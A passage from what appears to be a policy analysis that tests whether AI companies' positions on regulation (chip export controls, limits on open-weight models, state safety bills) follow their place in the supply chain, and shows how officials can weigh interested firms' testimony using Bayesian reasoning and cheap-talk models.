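Several verdicts are debatable. Google and OpenAI each suggested some limit on open-weight models before 2026 and then signed the letter against limits, so both are mixed. Microsoft counts as a hit on chip controls even though it opposed the Diffusion Rule, because the theory predicts that a cloud provider will resist controls on its own foreign data centers. Its 2023 proposal to check cloud customers would add a miss, but it isn't counted because it wasn't a response to anything officials had proposed.

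### The score against a simpler rule

The eleven companies took 32 positions. Complement economics predicted 21 of them correctly and 7 incorrectly, and the other 4 were mixed. If each mixed verdict counts as half a point, the theory's score is 23 out of 32, or 72%.

Nine of those positions can't be used to distinguish one layer from another. Eight concern preemption, on which the theory expects every layer to agree, and they mostly did. The US Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143* lists among its witnesses the heads of OpenAI, AMD and the cloud provider CoreWeave, as well as Microsoft's president. All four asked Congress to deal with differing state laws, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*. The ninth is Meta's defense of open weights, which anyone would expect from a company that publishes them. Complement economics correctly predicts 15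 of the remaining 23 positions, or 65%.

A much simpler rule is that every firm opposes every burden on itself. Taken literally, it doesn't predict a firm's stance on regulations that bind others, such as a model developer's stance on chip controls. If any restriction on the industry counts as a burden on every firm in it, the simple rule scores 16.5 out of 23, or 72%, slightly better than complement economics.

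Both explanations predict opposition in 14 of the 23 cases. Only the other nine, where complement economics predicts support, can provide evidence for one over the other.

| Positions where complement economics predicts support | Number | Complement economics | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developers on limits on open weights | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cloud providers and developers on chip controls | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
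| Developers on customer checks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 5.5 |

(The totals add up to more than nine because Microsoft opposed one chip control and supported another, and complement economics expected both.)

Nine positions are far too few to show which of the two rules predicts better. If Google counts as a cloud provider, its complaint that the Diffusion Rule was too strict becomes a correct prediction, and complement economics trails by only half a point. If only the 2026 letter counts on open weights, it trails by 3.5 points. But complement economics clearly helps explain positions on chip controls, where companies wanted restrictions on someone else's sales, though it adds very little on open weights.

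### The best and worst predicted layers

Complement economics correctly predicts all four discriminating positions from chip designers, all three from cloud providers and both from application builders. This is limited evidence for it, because eight of the nine positions were plain opposition, which the simple rule also predicts. The exception is Microsoft's position on chip controls.

Model developers are the worst predicted, with 6 out of 14. A coin toss would be expected to get 7.

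Application builders rarely take positions. Palantir and ServiceNow have one each, both from signing the same letter. Microsoft's final list of signatories also includes companies as varied as DoorDash, Spotify and Zendesk, so application builders will take a position when cheap models are at stake. There is too little evidence for a fair test of the prediction that they will support duties on developers. Outside the eleven companies, many more start-up founders and European companies signed letters against such duties than supported them, so by number of signatures the prediction fails badly. But some of the signatories had invested in developers or expected the rules to apply to themselves too, and hardly any application builder has given its view of developer duties alone.

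### Where the predictions failed

Anthropic accounts for three of the six discriminating misses, xAI for two and Google for one.

The largest group of wrong predictions comes from disagreements among developers. Layer predicts the same stance for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it is wrong about at least one of them whenever they split, as they often did in 2026. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. That September, OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee and Anthropic was skeptical of them, as Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Critics said the talks might let the industry police itself.

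Anthropic and OpenAI supported different bills in Illinois, and Anthropic also publicly opposed the liability shield that OpenAI backed, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," according to Fortune.

Google poses a different problem because it is both an infrastructure company and a frontier lab. It sells closed models, which limits on open weights would protect, and cloud services, which those limits would hurt. Axios wrote in July 2026 that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights, and contrasted infrastructure companies with frontier labs. Google signed the letter the same weekend. Scoring it as a developer is a judgment call, and it would be better to weight its two businesses by profit, using weights set in advance.

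OpenAI's stance changed even though it stayed in the same layer. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, backed SB 315 in 2026 and opposed the Massachusetts proposal within months. Google's position also changed, at least in public. By mid-July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the start. Demis Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews, and Sam Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States. Seven weeks later, Google and OpenAI were opposing mandatory evaluations in Massachusetts.

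This may not have been a reversal. All three plans favored national rules over separate state ones, so Google and OpenAI could object to the state bill without giving up on outside testing. Either way, a company's place in the supply chain changes too slowly to explain shifts in its stance over a few months.

### Five rival explanations

If beliefs about risk drive a company's stance, it should take the same side on many bills, even when that side costs it money. Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois liability shield is the best evidence that beliefs drive a company's stance. The shield would have protected Anthropic too, so a developer concerned only with costs should have supported it or kept quiet. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its reputation with cautious business customers, but that benefit seems small next to immunity from claims over catastrophic harm.

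A company's stance appears to depend less on the beliefs of its staff than on those of its leaders. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Willison. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios reported that employees of Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Yet OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal a few weeks later.

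If stance followed release policy, Meta and Mistral, which release open models, would side together against the closed developers, even though all of them are in the model layer. They did so on the first day of the open-weights letter, which is the best evidence for separating this explanation from layer alone, but the pattern lasted only a weekend. Release policy is also a poor predictor of stances on developer duties, because Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 alongside Meta, and Meta and Mistral split over the EU's code of practice.

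Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal and Anthropic supported it, although Google is far larger. This is strong evidence against size as an explanation for stance, because the largest developers should be the least concerned about fixed costs. If each evaluation under the proposal cost $5 million, three a year would take 3% of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million, but only 0.015% for one that earned $100 billion. Trade associations often argue that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that SB 315 would disproportionately harm start-ups, and asked them to reject it or at least remove the audits. Very few start-ups would need an audit, however, because the law's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

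Exposure to liability explains OpenAI's record better than its layer does. The company opposed SB 1047, which could have made developers liable for a catastrophe. It then backed the Illinois liability shield and SB 315, which requires audits but leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. A developer more concerned about lawsuits than about compliance work would take all three positions. The explanation works less well for the Massachusetts proposal, unless OpenAI worried that evaluators' findings would be used in court. It also fails for Anthropic, which was exposed to the same kind of claims and rejected the shield.

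A firm's relations with the government should affect its stance most when the government changes. OpenAI reversed its position on licensing between 2023 and 2025 while its layer stayed the same, which makes it the clearest case of politics predicting a stance better than economics.

The GAIN AI Act is evidence against explaining companies' stances by their political relations. White House officials were calling lawmakers to oppose the bill in November 2025, Axios reported, yet Microsoft had publicly backed it. Amazon kept its support private, which fits either a political or a supply-chain explanation, since it had reason to avoid offending both the White House and Nvidia. In September 2026, company leaders called for regulation even though President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A company's stance also partly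 shapes its political relations. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over military uses of its models, so Anthropic's isolation may be as much a result of its positions as a cause of them.

The explanation based on beliefs fits Anthropic best, and the one based on liability fits OpenAI best. But with five explanations and only six companies that took positions as developers, an analyst can find an explanation to fit each company after the fact.

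### Weaknesses in the evidence

Several of the eleven companies have invested in others on the list, so they are not fully independent of one another. Ten of the 23 discriminating positions also concern open weights, and most of those ten are signatures on a single letter. The 23 positions therefore provide less evidence than 23 independent ones would.

Trade associations make it harder to tell which firms want what. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, including the chip designer Arm, Microsoft, Meta and Moveworks, which makes an AI assistant for office workers. Microsoft also belongs to ITI, which is listed separately, so a count of supporters would include it twice. One company's executives can also steer an association. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that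 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct the Semiconductor Industry Association's lobbying to protect sales to China.

Companies also change the bills they later support. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 partly at Anthropic's request, according to CNHI, and the amendments moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic was therefore partly supporting its own changes. Its stance on the original text would be a better test, but companies often wait to endorse a bill until negotiations end.

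Anyone deriving predictions in late 2026 already knows what Nvidia and Microsoft did. The exception for controls on a provider's own data centers makes economic sense, but without it, the verdict on the prediction about Microsoft and chip controls would be mixed and the score would fall to 14.5 out of 23.

Public positions may also differ from private ones. The theory's best result, on chip controls, relies partly on a newspaper report about the GAIN AI Act that Reuters could not immediately verify. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the leak of a draft federal bill put Anthropic, a company known for promoting safety, on the defensive, but most companies' drafts never leak. Silence is also hard to interpret. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately answer a reporter's questions about SB 315, according to a news report reproduced by the Business and Human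 Rights Resource Centre, while a trade association that represents other AI companies opposed the bill.

### A test with predictions made in advance

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by publicly registering their predictions before the next bill appears. They can't know its exact contents, but they can predict companies' stances on likely provisions, such as annual audits, liability for catastrophes or identity checks on cloud customers. Supporters of each rival explanation should register predictions for the same companies at the same time. Each group would also have to record its exceptions and the measurements needed to apply them, such as a company's relative compliance costs.

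The sample should consist mainly of companies that earn nearly all their revenue in one layer. The signatories of the open-weights letter include many candidates:

- Groq and SambaNova in chips;
- CoreWeave, Lambda and DigitalOcean in cloud services;
- Cohere, AI21 and Reka in models;
- Zendesk and Notion in applications.

All of them have already opposed limits on open weights, so they would be useful only for testing other kinds of rules. Integrated companies should form a separate group, with profit weights fixed in advance.

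After the bill comes out and before legislators start amending it, the researchers would send every company the same questions about each provision. Direct questions would help most with application builders, who rarely volunteer an opinion. A refusal to answer would count as silence. Two people who don't know the predictions would then code each answer, with the company's name removed.

*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) uses a language model to code press coverage for whether a company supports or opposes an issue, whether the company or its chief executive took the stance, and whether the company was responding to criticism. In one set of answers, the model attributed 58 stances to companies and 11 to chief executives. Distinguishing the two would have helped with SB 1047, where xAI's only recorded position is a post by Elon Musk.

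Testing complement economics against the simple rule would require a much larger sample. Suppose it contained 40 independent positions on which the two disagree, so that exactly one of them is right each time. Complement economics would need to be right at least 26 times, because chance alone would produce a result that good only about 4% of the time. If its true accuracy were 70%, it would reach that threshold about four times in five. The eleven companies in the present sample supply only nine such positions, and those are not independent.

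The chip bills before Congress could serve as a trial run for predicting stance from layer, although their texts are already public. Lawmakers were pressing for at least four in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). One is the Remote Access Security Act, which covers chips rented through the cloud. Complement economics predicts that cloud providers and chip designers will oppose it and that American developers of closed models will support it.

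The MATCH Act allows a sharper prediction about Nvidia. The bill would restrict chipmaking machines and so hold back Nvidia's Chinese competitors, which gives Nvidia much less reason to oppose it than to oppose limits on its own sales. The tech industry had significant objections to all three bills that senators planned to add to the defense package, but the lobbying differed from bill to bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, so researchers should ask about each bill separately. If Nvidia fought the MATCH Act as hard as the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would be evidence against complement economics and for the simple rule.

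## How policymakers should weigh testimony from interested firms

A senator who hears Nvidia oppose a limit on chip sales learns little about whether the limit is wise, because Nvidia would probably oppose it either way. Testimony is evidence about a rule only to the extent that the witness would have testified differently if the facts were different.

An official can use Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a belief, to weigh a firm's testimony. The official starts with the odds that a regulation is harmful and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the firm would make its statement if the regulation were harmful divided by the probability that it would make the same statement if the regulation were beneficial.

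### What a predictable statement is worth

Suppose an official thinks a proposed chip control is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and that a chip firm would have a 95% chance of opposing it if it were harmful and a 90% chance if it were beneficial. If the firm opposes the control, the official's estimate of the probability that it is harmful should rise only from 50% to 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). Opposition from a neutral firm with a 60% chance of opposing harmful controls and a 20% chance of opposing beneficial ones would raise that estimate to 75%.

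| Witness | Opposes a harmful control | Opposes a beneficial control | Belief in harm after opposition | Belief in benefit after support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firm | 95% | 90% | 51% | 67% |
| Neutral firm | 60% | 20% | 75% | 67% |

The chip firm's support is much better evidence than its opposition. It supports 10% of beneficial controls and only 5% of harmful ones, so its support raises the official's estimate of the chance that a control is beneficial to 67%, as much as the neutral firm's support would. But the official will seldom hear it, because the chip firm supports only 7.5% of all controls in this example, compared with 60% for the neutral firm.

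Each additional witness of the same kind adds only a little evidence. It would take 21 chip firms, each judging the control independently, to change the official's view as much as one neutral firm would. Firms that sign a trade association's letter have not judged independently, so the letter should count as roughly one witness, however many members the association has. Late signatures on the open-weights letter also deserve little weight, because by then a company would have stood out by not signing.

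Nobody can measure these probabilities exactly, but a company's record is a rough guide. Complement economics predicted chip designers' positions well and model developers' positions no better than a coin toss. Being harder to predict does not make developers' testimony more informative. A company that opposed half of all rules, regardless of their merits, would be impossible to predict, and its testimony would leave the official's belief at 50%. OpenAI's position on licensing changed with the political climate between 2023 and 2025, so the change reveals little about whether licensing is a good idea.

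Strong opposition to a rule can also suggest that the rule would have an effect, though not that the effect would be bad. A chip designer, for example, has more reason to fight a control that would cut its sales than one that buyers could easily evade.

### When rival witnesses help

Companies choose their words knowing that officials will discount them. Economists have studied for decades how much officials should believe such testimony, and their answers depend mainly on whether the official can check a statement and whether the witnesses want different things.

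*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what economists call cheap talk, which is statements that a speaker can make freely and a listener cannot verify. It shows that a speaker whose goals differ from the listener's can credibly convey only vague information, and that the information can be more precise when their goals are closer.

Suppose the best strictness for a safety rule is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer knows the right value and wants a rule 0.1 laxer, while the official wants the right value but doesn't know it. Each one's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the rule and the strictness they want. If the official believed any exact number, the developer would understate it, so the official can't trust an exact number. But the developer can credibly say whether the right value is above or below 0.7.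 The official then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.85 or 0.35. If the right value is exactly 0.7, the developer wants 0.6, which is equally far from both choices. It therefore prefers 0.85 only when the right value is above 0.7, and has no reason to lie.

If the developer wanted a rule only 0.01 laxer than the policymaker did, it could credibly distinguish seven ranges. If it wanted one 0.25 laxer or more, nothing it said would help the policymaker. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that cheap talk is worthless in the extreme case where one party's gain is always the other's loss.

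A firm's recommendation to reject a bill is mostly what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that the firm loses nothing by saying it and the official can't verify it. The standard model of cheap talk assumes that the official knows how far the firm's goals differ from the public's. That is reasonable for Nvidia on chip sales, but not for Google, which has businesses in all four layers of the AI supply chain and may both gain and lose from the same rule.

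Testimony is more useful when an official can verify it. Suppose a developer has scored its model's danger from 1 to 10. It can show the official the score or withhold it, but cannot forge it. A developer with a score of 1 will show it. Silence then implies a score of at least 2, so a developer with a 2 will also show its score, and so on until only a developer with a 10 has no reason to speak. An official who assumes that a silent developer has the worst score can therefore learn the true score from a single interested witness.

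This works only if the official knows that the test exists and which result the developer would like to report. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) finds that an official this well informed may not need competing witnesses. A less informed official can rely on competition instead if the witnesses' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one company will reveal what another hides. In other cases the official needs both competing witnesses and informed skepticism.

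In the dispute over chip controls, firms' interests are almost opposed enough for policymakers to learn the facts from competing testimony. Anthropic raised the problem of chip smuggling while Nvidia was ridiculing stories about it, and Jensen Huang later conceded that smuggling was happening. But rivals can reveal only what they know, and no chip designer or application builder has seen a developer's unpublished safety tests. Competition between layers is therefore a poor substitute for an official who knows what to ask for when it comes to the most important facts about catastrophic risk.

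Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable fact as two ends of a continuum, and real testimony usually falls between them. A witness risks only embarrassment for predicting that a bill will destroy an industry, but risks prosecution for lying to Congress about a shipment.

Krishna and Morgan (2001) found in *A model of expertise* that an official who has heard from one biased expert always benefits from consulting a second with the opposite bias, but never from consulting one biased in the same direction. When the biases are opposed, a longer debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth.

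When the heads of OpenAI, AMD and CoreWeave testified alongside Microsoft's president, all four wanted Congress to deal with differing state laws. On preemption, the hearing was therefore like consulting one expert, even though the panel looked balanced because the companies came from different layers of the supply chain. Such a panel may well disagree on export controls. Krishna and Morgan's model assumes that every expert knows everything relevant, whereas AMD and OpenAI know different things. The witnesses after the first may therefore still have added some facts, though a state attorney general would probably have added more.

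Officials should choose opposing witnesses separately for each rule. Firms in rival layers of the supply chain often share an interest in having no rule at all, and in those cases the opposing witness has to come from outside the industry.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered how an official can motivate investigators to look for facts when the official can't see how hard they work and can reward them only according to the final decision. If one impartial investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out and the official keeps the status quo, just as if the investigator had found nothing, so hard work may earn no reward. Two advocates with opposing causes each have a stronger reason to keep looking.

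In AI policy, companies have a strong incentive to find evidence against rules that would cost them money. But the people a catastrophe would hurt have no comparably funded advocate, because each of them has only a small stake in any one bill.

### What researchers have found about capture in AI

These models begin with a witness's testimony, but companies can also influence which questions officials ask. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. It defines capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Under this definition, persuading Congress to pass a good law is not capture.

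The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that treated it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings and events | 13 |
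| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. They were mainly concerned about weak regulation or none, rather than the strict licensing that critics accused large developers of seeking. The possibility of companies overwhelming officials with information came up in only one interview, which fits the later finding by Tran and colleagues that businesses cite fewer sources than most other organizations.

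Interviewees also said that apparent agreement affects officials. One expert at a technical research organization called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence. In the Bayesian example, an official would overestimate the strength of the evidence by treating a letter from an association of 80 companies as 80 independent judgments.

The counts reflect which channels these experts considered important, not how much each channel changed policy. The researchers did not choose interviewees at random, and showed them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about which outcomes count as capture.

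Later research has found similar tactics. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines news articles published around large AI events. It identifies 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. Press coverage can show which tactics companies tried, but it seldom shows whether those tactics worked.

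Companies can also use safety research to argue against binding rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe two ways companies can use protective technology to reduce their legal burdens. They can avoid existing obligations, for example by processing encrypted or synthetic data partly to escape privacy law. They can also influence future law, and Yew and Judge argue that open model releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques can all serve this purpose.

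Yew and Judge's argument about evaluations matters most for catastrophic risk. They argue that developers present their tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but also describe the science of testing as too new to support detailed laws. Developers can then use the need for more research as a reason to postpone binding tests, while that research makes their voluntary tests look more credible. Yew and Judge cite Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which the company called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

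The two claims are compatible, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own precautions without being reliable enough to justify a fine. Anthropic later backed mandatory testing and audits, as a company would if its concern had been about timing. Yew and Judge argue only that officials should also consider the incentives behind the techniques, not that the techniques are ineffective.

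When a developer argues that the science is not ready for regulation, an official can ask what evidence would show that it is. A developer that objects only to timing should be able to name some, such as two laboratories getting the same result from the same test. If it keeps changing its answer as researchers meet each standard, the official should give the objection less weight.

### When a developer supports rules on itself

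A developer that asks for regulation may be admitting something true against its own interest. American courts admit some hearsay on a similar basis, when a statement is so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. But a developer may also support a rule because it expects the rule to hurt its competitors more.

Suppose a rule would cost one developer money, and that developer has a 30% chance of supporting the rule if it is beneficial and a 5% chance if it is harmful. An official who initially thinks the rule is 50% likely to be beneficial would raise that estimate to 86% after learning of the developer's support. Now suppose another developer would profit from the rule, and has a 90% chance of supporting it if it is beneficial and an 85% chance if it is harmful. That developer's support alone would raise the official's estimate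 only from 50% to 51%.

An official who thinks a developer is as likely as not to expect a profit from the rule should raise the belief to only 57%. The endorsement is also evidence that the developer expects to profit. It raises that probability from 50% to 83%, because developers that profit from a rule support it much more often than others do.

The official should be less suspicious of a developer's endorsement if few developers seek rules to gain an advantage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, although the paper opposes centralized AI regulation. Only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. If one developer in ten expects to profit from the rule,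 an endorsement raises the official's estimate of the probability that the rule is beneficial to 73%.

Officials can learn more about a developer's motive by looking at what it asks for. A company that wants to burden smaller rivals would probably seek low thresholds, while one that wants to escape a rule may propose a threshold just above its own size. Anthropic asked California to let officials raise SB 1047's thresholds, which is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out start-ups.

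Officials should also ask what a company would have to change if the rule it proposes took effect, because the proposal may leave its own practices largely untouched. OpenAI's proposed 2022 amendment to the EU's AI Act would have spared its own main model, and Google's 2024 suggestion on open weights would have required little change from Google. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law to make competitors match them while avoiding new costs themselves.

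The best test of why a company supports a safety bill is how it responds to an amendment that removes its advantage but keeps the safety duty. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a rule that added 4 to the better-prepared developer's unit cost and 10 to its rival's raised the better-prepared developer's profit from 1,111 to 1,156. Suppose legislators add a public testing service that cuts the rival's added cost to 4. The better-prepared developer's profit then falls to 1,024, below the 1,111 it would earn without the rule. It should now oppose the bill if it supported it only for the advantage, but should welcome the amendment if it wanted safer models.

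Legislators must be ready to adopt the amendment. Otherwise, a company can safely praise it, expecting it to fail. They should also change one provision at a time. When several change at once, as they did between SB 1047 and SB 53, nobody can tell which one changed a company's position.

None of this works on a general call for regulation, because it has no text to amend. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that the industry helped shape the government's approach to AI safety, yet much of the industry opposed even a narrow bill, SB 1047. Policymakers should give the September 2026 pledges to slow down, which most companies made without endorsing any bill, less weight than support for a specific duty backed by a fine.

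Officials should apply these tests to each position separately, because a company can pass on one bill and fail on the next. Anthropic supported SB 53, which spared its smaller competitors, but its draft federal bill would have let evaluators certify themselves. Passing the tests is evidence only that a company is sincere. An executive who sincerely expects a catastrophe may still be wrong about how likely it is or whether a particular rule would prevent it.

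### Practical measures

Legislators and agencies could require every witness to declare its supply-chain interests. A one-page form could list the company's revenue by layer, its investments in other AI companies, its largest suppliers and customers, and whether the proposed rule would apply to it. It would have shown SAP's investment in Aleph Alpha, for example. Trade associations could also name any member that disagrees with their position. ITI's 2025 letter against the GAIN AI Act would have been more useful with those names, since two ITI members, Microsoft and Amazon, reportedly supported the bill.

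The form would take little effort, but it would show only which position a witness's interests favor, not how much the witness had distorted the facts. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence.

Officials could also ask witnesses to separate facts and forecasts from recommendations. The debate over the Chip Security Act's location checks contains all three.

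| Kind of statement | Example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Public fact | Timing a signal can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best | Repeat the measurement |
| Private fact | The number of exported chips a company cannot account for | Inspect the company's records |
| Forecast | Chinese manufacturers will advertise their chips as "tracking-free" | Write it down and check it later |
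| Recommendation | Congress should drop the bill | Discount it according to the witness's interest |

Public facts can be quick to check. An official needed only to read SB 1047's definition of a developer to reject Andreessen Horowitz's claim about who the bill would cover.

Forecasts take longer to check, but checking them can give a witness who expects to return a reason to be accurate. *A Theory of Advocates* models an advocate who advises the same planner on a series of decisions. Each time, the planner learns how accurate the last recommendation was, which gives the advocate less reason to distort the next one. Legislative committees rarely keep records of how accurate their witnesses have been. A committee could publish each company's main predictions about a bill and compare them with what had happened two years after it took effect. This would be most useful for bills that pass,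 because there would be less to compare if a bill failed.

Policymakers need the underlying data to assess claims about facts that only the firm knows. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But a developer can choose which data to send. For example, it might run ten tests for dangerous abilities and submit only the three with reassuring results. An agency should therefore ask for a list of every test the company ran, because only then can it treat a missing result as a bad sign.

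Companies will object that their rivals or attackers could use the data. An agency can address much of this objection by reviewing the data confidentially, but the public then has to trust the agency. Yew and Judge note that Britain's AI Security Institute often does not publish its evaluation results or reveal whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. An agency could still publish a short verdict on whether the data support the company's claim without releasing the data.

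In-house government experts make all the other measures more effective because they know which tests to ask for. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance seek expertise from those who have it, but that the dominant technology companies that supply it "are not disinterested." Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in government, for example by fully funding NIST, the federal standards agency.

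Government experts can also have conflicts of interest. Companies and their lobbying firms recruit congressional staff who know AI policy, and outside organizations sometimes pay for technical staff in government. Longer waiting periods before officials can join a regulated company would reduce the conflict, but could also discourage good engineers from taking government jobs. Higher pay would help without that drawback, and it would cost little compared with the damage these laws aim to prevent. Fifty specialists at $400,000 a year would cost $20 million, while California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage.

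Governments could also pay for testimony from people no company represents. Industry organizations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. Dewatripont and Tirole give a reason to fund an advocate rather than the usual remedy, an impartial expert committee. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends their work, finds that partisan agents also cost less to hire than impartial ones. Many American states already pay a public advocate to argue for consumers when an electric utility asks to raise prices. A similar office could argue for the people a catastrophe would harm, and have the right to see the evidence companies submit.

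Such an office's budget might depend on AI seeming dangerous, so officials would have to discount its recommendations too. They should also look at who funds outside researchers. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to a fund that supports independent safety research, according to Yew and Judge. A public body could distribute the same money without letting the companies influence who receives it.

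Independent research is most useful when every company with a stake prefers the same answer. Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha all told European lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI instead of AI models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines this advice using a model in which a developer chooses the initial safety and performance of a general-purpose technology and a specialist then adapts it. In this model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rules at all, probably because the developer leaves more of the work to the specialist. Appropriate standards for both the developer and the specialist can improve safety and performance. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but lawmakers can ask the companies about this specific danger.

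### The ad hominem objection

When officials must take a firm's word for something, they can discount its testimony for interest without committing an ad hominem fallacy, because the firm's reasons for saying it are part of the evidence. Once they have checked the claim independently, the firm's interest no longer matters. The firm's interest is also irrelevant to whether its arguments are sound. If Nvidia's lawyers show that a bill contradicts itself, for example, the contradiction exists regardless of Nvidia's interest in the bill.

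Discounting a statement also does not mean believing the opposite. In the first example, the chip firm's opposition still made the official more confident that the control was harmful, though only by one percentage point. An official who concluded that a rule must be good because Nvidia opposed it would make a worse mistake than one who took Nvidia at its word.

Companies can also exploit suspicion of interested parties. *Merchants of Doubt*, by Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, models industry-backed groups that try to discredit nonprofits that bring scientific knowledge to policymakers. If acting is burdensome for the policymaker, a little doubt about the nonprofit may be enough to prevent action. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how AI companies and investors sometimes accuse others of regulatory capture to defeat rules they dislike. Wei and colleagues also question whether such accusations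 are sincere when they seem to serve the accuser's interests.

Policymakers can best guard against biased testimony by applying the same skepticism to every witness. The shipment-tracking companies that stood to gain from the Chip Security Act deserve about as much skepticism as Nvidia. Donors can also influence advocacy groups' testimony, as grants and consulting work can influence academics'.

A stronger objection is that companies know things nobody else does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired senior government experts on cybercrime. The witnesses mixed helpful information with claims that suited the company. An official who ignored them would have missed the helpful information.

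A company's special knowledge rarely covers everything it testifies about. Nvidia knows better than anyone whether its chips can report their location without slowing down or creating a security flaw, so Congress should ask it. Nvidia has much less of an advantage in predicting whether Chinese companies would keep relying on American chips, because that depends on decisions made in Beijing. Likewise, Anthropic knows what its models did in its own tests, but not how much a chip export rule would slow a Chinese rival.
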